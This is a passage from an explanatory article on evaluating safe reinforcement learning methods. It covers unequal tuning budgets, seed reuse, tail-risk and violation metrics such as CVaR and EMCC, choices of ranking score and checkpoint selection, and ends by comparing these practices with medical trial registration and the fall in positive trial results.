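The table extends that example to other numbers of settings, keeping the true average cost at 30 and the standard deviation at 8. The expected maximum is the average highest value among as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are settings, and the reported cost is the average for the best setting.

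| Settings tried | Expected maximum | Reported cost, one seed per setting | Reported cost, five seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17.7 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.9 | 21.0 |

Even with five seeds per setting, searching over ten settings brings an unsafe method under the limit of 25. If the new method gets 100 settings and an identical baseline gets two, the new method appears 7 points safer. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes the whole difference.

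The second distortion remains when the chosen settings are rerun on new seeds. Settings usually affect performance, so a longer search finds one that is really better. Suppose that the true returns of a method's settings have a standard deviation of 6, and that measuring each setting with five seeds adds noise with a standard error of 3.6. The measured returns then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 3.6²), or about 7. The best of 20 settings will appear 13 points better than an average setting. About 74% of that (6² divided by 7²) is real, so the advantage on new seeds is 9.6 points. For an identical algorithm that gets only two settings, the advantage is 2.9 points. On new seeds, the first algorithm would therefore still beat the second by 6.7 points, and only an equal search could correct this.

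### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how much worse tuned settings perform on new seeds. They let automatic search programs tune standard algorithms with a budget of ten full training runs, then trained the winning settings on ten seeds that the search had not used. On Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum and a lower score is better, a program called DEHB found settings that scored 71 on its single tuning seed but averaged 341 on the test seeds.

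Tuning on more seeds did not reliably help. With five tuning seeds, DEHB's settings scored 79 during the search and 465 on the test seeds. Random search did better on this task, scoring 88 on three tuning seeds and 99 on the test seeds. Eimer and colleagues think that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. These figures are for return on small tasks, and the factor of four may not hold elsewhere, but they show that a score on the tuning seeds can be almost useless for predicting performance on new seeds.

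A paper that reports a new method's results on the seeds used to tune it, but the baselines' results on fresh seeds, gives the new method an unfair advantage. Eimer and colleagues note that authors rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing, so readers usually can't tell whether this happened.

They also answer the objection that tuning every baseline properly takes too much compute. IDAAC's developers used 810 runs to tune its settings for the Procgen video games. On three of those games, DEHB needed only 64 runs to find settings with a slightly better average rank.

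### One setting for every task

Giving methods equal search budgets doesn't show how much each method's performance depends on tuning. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) propose a measure of this dependence. They rescale the scores on each task so that tasks are comparable. A method's sensitivity is then its average score with the best setting for each task, minus its average score with the best single setting for all tasks.

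In an example with two tasks and three settings, setting A scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.3 on the second, B scores 0.4 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 on both. Tuning separately for each task gives an average of 0.9, while the best single setting, C, averages 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.2.

Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO and six variants of it on five simulated robots, with 625 settings and 200 runs of each. The variants rescale some of the quantities that PPO learns from, which many researchers believe makes the algorithm easier to tune. The three variants that rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, all improved the tuned score but also increased sensitivity. In two of the three, sensitivity rose more than performance. All three would look like plain improvements in a results table with separately tuned settings.

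The measure depends on which tasks and settings go into it, and adding easy tasks can make a method look less sensitive. It also takes a lot of computation, about 4.5 years of GPU time in this study.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and allow each method only one setting for all tasks. Researchers run every setting a few times on each task, convert the scores to a common scale, and pick the setting with the best average. They then run that setting many more times, for example 100 per task, and report those results.

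One reason to choose a single setting for all tasks is that it pools the evidence, so it needs fewer runs than tuning for each task separately. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times with each setting, then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned separately for each task with fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers on one task and 7% on the easiest. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% on Acrobot.

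Using a single setting for all tasks can also reveal failures. A neural network version of Q-learning looked reliable on all six tasks when each task had its own settings, but with one setting for all, it did worse than random actions on two of them. The ranking of the four algorithms stayed the same.

In a simulator, one can fairly object that engineers do tune their systems for the job at hand and care about a method's best performance. On a physical robot, though, every tuning run does damage. If each run has 250,000 hazard steps, the figure given earlier for a run exactly at the limit, trying 20 settings with three seeds each adds 15 million. The reported cost rate omits these steps because it covers only the final runs. A benchmark for safe RL would also need a different selection rule, because a good average over tasks can include a serious violation on one of them. It could discard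 every setting that breaks the limit on any task and then compare the average returns of the rest.

### The same question in CRAX

The best evidence on how tuning affects safe RL methods comes from CRAX, the fast benchmark used in the 20-seed experiment. Tomilin and colleagues took most of its default settings from software that others had tuned for unconstrained walking and running. They varied one setting at a time for four safe RL methods on three tasks, with three seeds each.

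The largest effect came from PPO's clip, the general setting that changed the ranking on the pushing task, Point Push. The clip limits how much an update can gain from changing an action's probability. At 0.3, moving the probability more than 30% up or down brings no further gain, and at 0.1 the limit is 10%. The table gives the results on Point Push after 300 million steps.

| Method | Reward, clip 0.3 | Reward, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.3 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
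|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | no clip | 24.2 | no clip |

P3O raises a penalty on cost while the agent breaks the limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy. With the default settings, FOCOPS clearly outperforms the other three methods. It also has the best safe score on this task in the benchmark's main results, which use the same defaults. With the lower clip, the other three methods all outperform FOCOPS.

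FOCOPS has no clip, but it can also be tuned. In a second sweep, with 500 million steps per run, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the setting that penalises large policy changes from 1.5 to 0.5, and FOCOPS's reward rose from 52.8 to 71.2, closing much of the gap. Running every method at common defaults favoured FOCOPS, because the defaults held back the three methods that use the clip more.

The effect also depends on the task. On Point Goal, the same change to the clip raised the three rewards only from about 34 to 37, roughly level with FOCOPS.

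Cost behaved very differently from reward. Across FOCOPS and the two Lagrangian methods, only one configuration exceeded the cost limit by more than 1.5 on Point Goal and Point Push. Increasing the learning rate of PPO-Lagrangian's weight tenfold left its final cost between 24.5 and 25.2 on both tasks. These results are evidence that tuning alone does not decide which methods comply, and they make it less likely that the Lagrangian methods complied well in Safety Gym only because of hand-tuning. They provide little evidence about CPO, which is not among the seven safe methods in CRAX.

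There were exceptions. On the robot-arm task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose to 32 without the term that rewards varied actions, and P3O's reached 49.8 at a low learning rate. PPOSauté, which shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains, was the most sensitive to its settings. One value of its budget setting produced costs of 84 to 102, and another produced costs of 0.2 to 11.4 but negative reward on two of the three tasks. The sweeps measured cost only at the end of training, so they do not show whether the settings affected violations before then.

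### What a fair tuning report contains

Eimer and colleagues set out a procedure that applies equally to the new method and to every baseline. Adapted to safe RL, a report of it would state:

- which hyperparameters the researchers searched and over what ranges, and where the values of the others came from
- how they searched, how many settings they tried for each method, and how many runs and steps each setting received
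- which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing, with no overlap
- the rule for choosing the winner, including how it treats return and cost
- whether each task had its own settings
- the results of all settings tried, along with the final values
- for settings copied from earlier work, the source and how its authors had found them

If the history of a copied setting is unknown, Eimer and colleagues prefer tuning again.

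The selection rule needs particular care in safe RL, because the setting with the highest return among those that met the limit during tuning may actually be over it. A setting with a true average cost of 27 passes a three-seed test 33% of the time, as calculated earlier. If a researcher tries 20 such settings, the chance that none of them passes is about 1 in 3,000. The search will almost always find a setting that looks safe, and only the test seeds can show that it is over the limit.

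Equal budgets can also be hard to define. Eimer and colleagues ask for the same budget and search space for all methods, but FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian have different hyperparameters. Researchers can use identical ranges for shared hyperparameters and give each method the same total number of runs. The search is then less thorough for a method with more hyperparameters, which is a reasonable handicap because anyone who adopts the method will face the same problem.

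Testing 20 settings with three tuning seeds each, then running the best setting on 20 test seeds, takes 80 runs per method on each task. A PPO run on the robot-arm task took 13 minutes in CRAX, so 80 runs would take about 17 hours. On a simulator 25 times slower, the smallest speed difference measured between CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, they would take 18 days.

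## Average cost and the worst episodes: the choice of metric

A comparison with enough seeds and fair tuning can still mislead if it uses the wrong metric. Most of the results so far use the average cost per episode, because the constraint limits an average. Researchers could also use the same episodes to report the cost of the worst ones, the share that exceed the limit, or the longest stretch of unsafe steps. Methods often rank differently on these metrics.

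### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming measure conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed, so 95% of episodes have a cost of at most F⁻¹(0.95). Tetteh and Fleming set α = 0.1 and test each policy on 100 episodes, so their CVaR estimate is the mean of the ten highest costs. Their example policy has zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten, which gives a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 100. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is no higher than the cost limit of 25. A tail-safe policy can still exceed the limit in single episodes.

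Because costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall mean. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove a version of this bound in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. A policy that just meets an average limit of 25 could therefore average 250 in its worst tenth of episodes. Their algorithm adjusts its penalty according to the CVaR of recent episodes, but their main results table gives only mean costs, so readers can only use the bound to limit how bad the tail could be. On HalfCheetah, their method's mean cost is 0, which rules out a bad tail in the tested episodes. On Ant, it is 3.57, so the worst tenth could average up to about 36.

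An estimate from 100 episodes is also rough. In the 90-and-ten example, the number of bad episodes in a fresh sample of 100 varies around ten. The estimated CVaR is 70 if there are seven bad episodes, but still 100 if there are 13, so the estimate is never too high and averages about 88. Estimates are even less reliable when disasters are rare. Suppose that a robot is stuck in a hazard for the whole of one episode in 200, at a cost of 1,000, and incurs no cost in the others. Its true mean is 5 and its true CVaR is 50, but 61% of 100-episode tests will contain no such episode and give zero for both.

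### Nine results on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. PointGoal2 is a denser version of PointGoal1 with fragile objects added, and in PointButton1 the robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. One of the algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian, adds a Lagrangian weight to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from a stored record of past steps. They ran the final policy of each training run on 100 new layouts, with the random part of its action choice switched off. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the average cost of the other 90 episodes.

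| Method | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
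| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, so none of the nine results is safe in the tail. But the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, fits only one of them, CPO on PointGoal1, which had a mean cost of 19, a worst-tenth cost of 139 and a return of only 2.9. In the other eight, the mean cost was already over the limit of 25, so anyone reading an ordinary results table would have rejected the method.

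In seven rows, the other 90 episodes also average more than 25, so those policies routinely exceed the limit. Only CPO on PointGoal1 and SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 show the pattern that CVaR is meant to detect, in which most episodes are fairly safe and a few are very bad.

The evidence is also limited. The table covers nine of the 15 pairs of method and task, and the most extreme figure, 18.2 times the limit, comes from a single training run. CPO's mean of 19 is taken over three runs, some of which may have exceeded the limit. Training lasted one million steps, a tenth as many as Ray and colleagues used for the same robot in Safety Gym, which may be why so many methods still exceeded the limit on average. The results therefore can't show how large the tail would have been if the same methods had trained until they met the limit on average.

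A second set of experiments produced two more cases, both on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming built for the study, had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. Allowing for rounding, OQ-SAC's tail was ten times its mean, the maximum possible ratio, so nearly all of its cost fell in the worst ten episodes. Both policies earned almost no return.

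The clearest example of a policy that did its task comes from a side experiment on PointGoal1 with one hazard instead of the usual eight. The return was 27.9, and 90 of the 100 episodes stayed within the limit, but the CVaR was 40.9. Tetteh and Fleming don't give the mean cost for this run, but it would have been only 26.6 even if all 90 compliant episodes had cost exactly 25, so the mean was almost certainly within the limit. One run with one hazard is limited evidence, but it is the situation the paper warns about, where the average cost meets the limit and the worst episodes exceed it.

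### Why some tails are easier to control

Tetteh and Fleming also asked whether stricter training could bring the tail within the limit without losing the return. On PointGoal1 they tried four approaches:

- letting the agent pursue reward only in states from which it is predicted to be able to stay safe
- showing the agent how much of its cost budget remains
- tying the Lagrangian weight to the worst of the last ten episodes, or to their mean and spread
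- predicting the whole distribution of future cost for each action, and penalising its upper end

They plotted 17 policies, including one trained without a constraint, and none was tail-safe. As the penalty on cost rose, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130. In the worst navigation episodes, cost built up over long stretches, perhaps because a robot that hardly moves can stay in a hazard.

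In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for three of the four bodies. For the fourth, it was tail-safe on four of five seeds, and the remaining run had a CVaR of 28.3. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were never tail-safe.

Tail safety does not seem to depend on the new method. OQ-SAC stayed tail-safe on two locomotion tasks when either of its two main components was removed. SAC-Lagrangian, an ordinary Lagrangian method, was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah when its training cost limit was lowered from 25 to 10. It reached a CVaR of 0 with a return of 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. This was one run, and the paper reports the best of three training limits, so the result shows that such a policy exists but not how reliably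 the method finds one.

Tetteh and Fleming think what matters is how often an agent can be safe and productive in the same episode. In 200 tests on HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC met the limit every time, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1 it sometimes combined safety with a high return, but only 7% of the episodes were within the limit. The HalfCheetah runner can slow down a little and keep most of its reward, whereas on PointButton1 hazards may lie between the robot and its goal.

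The experiment that varied the number of hazards partly supports this. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return dropped to 6.8 and the CVaR reached 397. The run with two hazards doesn't fit the pattern, because the agent learned nothing useful (its return was −0.4) and its CVaR was 116, even though 94% of its episodes were within the limit. Each setting had one seed, and no setting was tail-safe. Every locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

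None of the methods is tail-safe on these navigation tasks, so a benchmark that recorded only whether each method is tail-safe would give no basis for choosing between them. Reporting each method's CVaR alongside its return is more informative.

### Harm during training

CVaR, as used here, describes the finished policy. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues also measured harm during training, recording the cost rate alongside return and episodic cost. They acknowledged that the choice of cost rate was debatable, but argued mainly that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They also preferred to count all costs instead of only the cost above the limit, because equal total costs usually carry equal risk.

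The two metrics can rank the same training runs differently. Suppose one run has a cost of 24 in each of 10,000 episodes, and another has a cost of 5 in 9,000 episodes and 65 in the remaining 1,000. The first run never exceeds the limit but spends 240,000 steps in hazards. The second exceeds the limit by a total of 40,000 but spends only 110,000 steps in hazards. The second run therefore has the lower cost rate, while the first has less excess cost.

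Ray and colleagues chose a rate over a total so that readers could compare runs of different lengths, but warned that averaging over a much longer run could hide early harm. If an agent spends 10% of its first two million steps in hazards and 1% of the next eight million, its cost rate is 0.028, above the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit. Training for another ten million steps at 1% lowers the rate to 0.019, although the agent has spent 100,000 more steps in hazards.

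None of these measures accounts for how unsafe steps are spread out. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that one long violation is worse than several short ones, and propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each training episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They keep the highest value from each batch of episodes collected between updates, then average the worst tenth of these values separately for each third of training. An EMCC of 0.5 means that in the worst batches, the longest continuous violation lasted half an episode on average.

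They compared five methods with three seeds each. These are three of the results on PointCircle1, where a robot earns reward for circling and must stay inside a boundary:

| Method | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 75 |
| CPO | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182 |

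SAC-Lagrangian has the best EMCC of the five methods in the last third of training, but it also has the highest cost rate and a final cost seven times the limit. CPO is the only method that meets the limit. A robot that keeps crossing the boundary and coming back gets a low EMCC no matter how often it does this. Whether that is safer depends on the harm. Duration matters for a motor that overheats, but if the robot can hit a person each time it crosses, the number of crossings matters more.

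The comparison is also flawed because TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 20 episodes per batch on this task, while SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The highest value in a batch is therefore a maximum over 20 episodes for the first two and the value of a single episode for SAC-Lagrangian. Suppose that two agents behave identically. In one episode out of a hundred, each commits a single violation that lasts for 90% of the episode, and there are no other violations. With one episode per batch, the EMCC is 0.09. With 20, about 18% of batches contain a bad episode, so every batch in the worst tenth has one, and the EMCC is 0.9. This difference in batch size may explain part of SAC-Lagrangian's advantage on PointCircle1.

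The flaw does not undermine every result. On one of the small two-dimensional tasks that Eckel and colleagues designed, SAC-Lagrangian had a higher EMCC than TRPO-Lagrangian throughout training, despite the favourable batch size. But TRPO-Lagrangian's low values came from an agent that had settled on a short path through the forbidden area. They point out that a low EMCC has to be read together with the cost curve, which here stayed above the limit.

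### How the winner changes

Safety Gym's ranking rule puts staying within the cost limit ahead of return. In the earlier table from that paper, TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest normalised violations, followed by PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, PPO and TRPO. Only the two Lagrangian methods come close to staying within the limit, and the rule does not rank one above the other because one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate.

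Combining return and violation into a single score gives a different answer. Each score in the next table is the return minus a weight times the violation. Ray and colleagues did not use such a score and argued against fixed trade-offs of this kind, so the weights are only illustrations.

| Method | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | **0.53** | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| PPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
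| CPO | 0.49 | **0.37** | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.31** |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

With a weight of 0.5, the order is almost the reverse of the ranking by violation. The two algorithms that ignore cost rank highest, and only the order of the two Lagrangian methods stays the same. TRPO ranks first for any weight below about 0.58, CPO between 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above that. An author could defend any of the three weights, and each puts a different algorithm first using the same experiments.

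The CRAX benchmark has a similar split without any artificial weights. Tomilin and colleagues tested each method in 24 settings (eight tasks at three difficulty levels each) and summarised its results with two numbers. The first is the share of settings in which its average cost was below 25. The second is its number of wins, or settings in which it had the highest reward of all the methods whose average cost was below 25.

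| Method | Safe settings | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| PPO (ignores cost) | 12% | 2 |

P3O has the most wins, and PPO-Lagrangian is the safest. Tomilin and colleagues name P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest baselines, which gives more weight to wins. But a count of wins leaves out safety failures, and P3O broke the limit in seven of the 24 settings. PPO-Lagrangian broke it once and PPO 21 times, yet PPO-Lagrangian is no better than PPO by wins. The share of safe settings matters more to an engineer who has a new task and can't test first, while wins would matter more to someone who can test several methods and discard the unsafe ones.

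Both numbers also depend on a sharp cut-off at 25. In the tuning experiments, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and PPO with a PID-controlled weight stayed close to that limit under most settings, so a small change in measured cost could change a method's label from safe to unsafe.

Authors sometimes design the score themselves. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that focuses on rare, very high-cost episodes. To compare it with four others, they divided the average return during training by the sum of a small constant and the share of episodes that broke the limit, then normalised the result. Their method scored highest on seven of eight tasks. On three of those seven, all speed-limit tasks, it led the next method by 0.005 or less, with scores of about 0.2.

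When violations are rare, a ratio like this is very sensitive to the constant in the denominator. Suppose one method has a return of 10 and violations in 1% of episodes, and another has a return of 20 and violations in 3%. If the constant is 0.001, the first scores 909 and the second 645. If it is 0.1, the first scores 91 and the second 154. Gao and colleagues published the formula and separate curves for return and cost, so readers can compare the methods in other ways. But the score rewards what their method was built to do, and readers can't tell whether they chose the score before or after seeing the results.

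If a new method and a baseline are equally good and an author compares them on four unrelated measures, the new method has a 94% chance of leading on at least one. Real measures of cost are correlated, which lowers that figure, but an author who can choose the measure after seeing the results still has an advantage, as do medical researchers who switch outcomes after seeing their data.

### Clean records and chosen checkpoints

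A system with zero observed violations can still have a nonzero violation rate. The earlier formula, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, gives the highest violation rate p consistent with n clean episodes. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one episode in 10,000 breaks the limit, a researcher needs 30,000 clean episodes. If one of those episodes contains a violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

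Testing on this scale is practical in simulation. With 1,000 steps per episode, 30,000 episodes take 30 million steps, or 6% of a CRAX training run. At CRAX's top speed of about a million steps per second, that takes half a minute. At the peak speeds that Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium, it would take between 25 minutes and three hours. The time saved is a weak reason for the habit of testing on 100 episodes or fewer.

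The bound holds for one fixed policy, tested on independent episodes drawn from the conditions in which people will use it. It does not limit how severe a violation would be. It also fails if the researcher chose the policy because it did well on those same episodes, which can easily happen when selecting among checkpoints.

Training programs save many checkpoints, and the cost often swings from one to the next. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true average cost of 30, and that the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 30. A researcher tests each checkpoint and reports the lowest measured average. With ten test episodes per checkpoint, the standard error is 9.5. The lowest of 20 averages is typically 1.87 standard errors below the true cost, so the reported cost is about 12. With 100 episodes it is about 24, still just inside the limit, and with 1,000 it is about 28.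 In each case, testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would give an average cost of 30 in expectation.

Selection is even more harmful when failures are rare. With three checkpoints of the robot that gets stuck once in 200 episodes, there is a 94% chance that at least one incurs no cost in a 100-episode test.

New test episodes remove the luck but don't settle which checkpoint to report. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs on the Ant task, the logged return was 2,715 about two thirds of the way through training, and the final policy's return was −628. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first includes exploratory actions. Still, an author who reported the best checkpoint would have presented the run as a success even though the final policy failed. Choosing a checkpoint is legitimate if the rule is part of the method and every baseline gets the same treatment. The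 claim then covers training and selection together, and anyone who uses the method has to run the tests that selection requires.

### Reporting frequency and severity together

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* has some of the fullest safety tables in this literature. Its method, PS2-RL, corrects actions when necessary so that a backup policy can still bring the system back to safety. In one test, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that leaves its lane, but must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. The researchers trained each method with ten seeds and ran 1,000 episodes per seed. For each method, they report the share of safe episodes among all 10,000, a typical share per seed with a 95% interval, and the largest distance by which the vehicle left the lane.

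| Method | Safe episodes | 95% interval per seed | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 64.2% | 32.5–99.6% | 76.94 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0–66.7% | 1.03 m |
| MPS, an earlier safety method | 97.8% | 97.5–98.2% | 0.67 m |
| SAC with a high penalty | 100% | 100–100% | 0.00 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100–100% | 0.00 m |

CPO kept to the lane about twice as often as SAC-Lagrangian, but its worst excursion was about 75 times as large. The two measures rank the algorithms in opposite order, so a table with only one of them would support only one ranking. The intervals also show that MPS failed at nearly the same rate with every seed, so a buyer would know what to expect, while CPO's result depended heavily on the seed.

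SAC with a high penalty has the same perfect record as PS2-RL, but only PS2-RL has a mathematical proof of safety, and that proof assumes an accurate model of the vehicle. For each method, 10,000 episodes without a violation put the average failure rate of the ten tested policies below about 0.03%. On the second task, in which a quadrotor must fly a loop under a ceiling, PS2-RL again had no violations, while the penalty method exceeded the ceiling in about one episode in 1,000, by at most 4 millimetres. These failures are visible only in the other two columns. The penalty method's typical share of safe episodes per seed still rounds to 100%, because the researchers used the interquartile mean, which discards the worst seeds.

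Even these tables leave out the cost of the worst tenth of episodes and any harm done during training. Authors could publish the return and cost of every test episode, labelled by seed and checkpoint, so that they don't have to guess which figures readers will need. With 20 seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed, the file would have 20,000 lines, and anyone could use it to calculate the mean, the CVaR and the share of violations. To calculate the EMCC, they would also need the cost of each training step.

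## Trial registration and the fall in positive results

With a complete file of test episodes, readers can recalculate any metric, but they can't tell which metric the authors chose before seeing the results, or how many other experiments they left out. Medicine addresses both problems with trial registration, which is preregistration in a public database. The entry stays there even if the results are disappointing and nobody publishes them.

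### How registration became compulsory

In 1997, the US Congress passed the first federal law on trial registration. It required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to create a public register of trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. According to *History, Policies, and Laws*, the register's own account of its origins, ClinicalTrials.gov opened on 29 February 2000 and at first listed mainly NIH-funded studies.

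Medical journals then made registration hard to avoid. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began recruiting from July 2005. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed 20 fields that researchers had to fill in, including the target sample size, ethics approval, and the primary outcome and when it would be measured, such as blood pressure at 12 months. The editors would reject entries with blank or meaningless fields, because some drug companies had been typing "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials.gov*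 (2019) credits the editors' rule with a dramatic rise in registered studies.

The editors required registration for trials meant to change how doctors treat patients. They exempted trials that mainly look for unknown toxic effects, and for the first two years they decided case by case on trials meant to explore the biology of a disease, because compulsory registration of early work might slow innovation.

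In 2007, a second federal law extended the duty to register to more kinds of trials and required researchers to post summary results, including side effects. The detailed regulation under that law dates to 2017, according to the National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov registered studies line graph*.

The journal editors enforce their rule by refusing papers. Under the 2007 law, offenders can lose NIH grants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them up to $10,000 a day. The FDA first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and may fine offenders who do not correct the violation within 30 days. As of April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 but only eight formal notices since 2021. The table of those eight notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page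 shows no fines. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Registration makes it possible to see that 29.6% of the trials that very probably owe results have posted none, according to the FDA's (2026) own analysis.

### Seventeen of 30, then two of 25

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected the drug and dietary supplement trials for heart and artery disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012 and that had direct costs above $500,000 a year. They recalculated the relative risk for each trial's primary outcome (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without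 it) and counted a benefit or harm only if the 95% confidence interval excluded 1.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| On ClinicalTrials.gov before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Primary outcome named in the paper | 23 | 25 |
| Diagram accounting for all participants | 5 | 14 |
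| Comparison with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

A fall this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005). But some trials counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes, while others used bodily measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can improve without saving lives. Judging by the outcomes in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 14 of the 30 earlier trials and 21 of the 25 later ones counted deaths and illness. Seven of those 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, but only one of the 21 later ones did. The move towards counting deaths and illness therefore explains little of the fall.

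### What else changed around 2000

In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, all the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were. Anything else that changed at about the same time therefore fits the figures equally well. To separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes, Kaplan and Irvin would have needed some unregistered later trials or some registered earlier ones.

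The timing also raises a difficulty for the registration explanation. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether a trial was registered before publication, which is a much weaker condition than registration before the first patient. According to the start dates in their table, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register did not yet exist. One of those 18 showed a benefit, as did one of the seven that started later, so success was already rare among trials that began before registration was possible. Late registration can still prevent outcome switching if the researchers have not yet seen their results, but there was hardly time for it to matter for the two trials published in 2000.

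Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall. Benefits would have been harder to show if later trials had compared new drugs with effective older ones instead of placebos, but the share using a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry-funded trials usually report more positive results, yet the fall happened even though 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Greater precision should have helped trials detect more benefits, so it would not explain the fall either. The two researchers thought a shortage of good new drugs was an unlikely explanation because nearly all the treatments had been studied before.

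Kaplan and Irvin also dismissed selective publication as an explanation, because hiding failed trials makes results look better and so cannot explain a fall. But if researchers hid failures less often in the later period, the success rate would drop even if the trials themselves did not change. Kaplan and Irvin found only ten unpublished trials, however, and even if all ten were failures from the earlier period, the earlier success rate would still be 17 of 40, or 43%.

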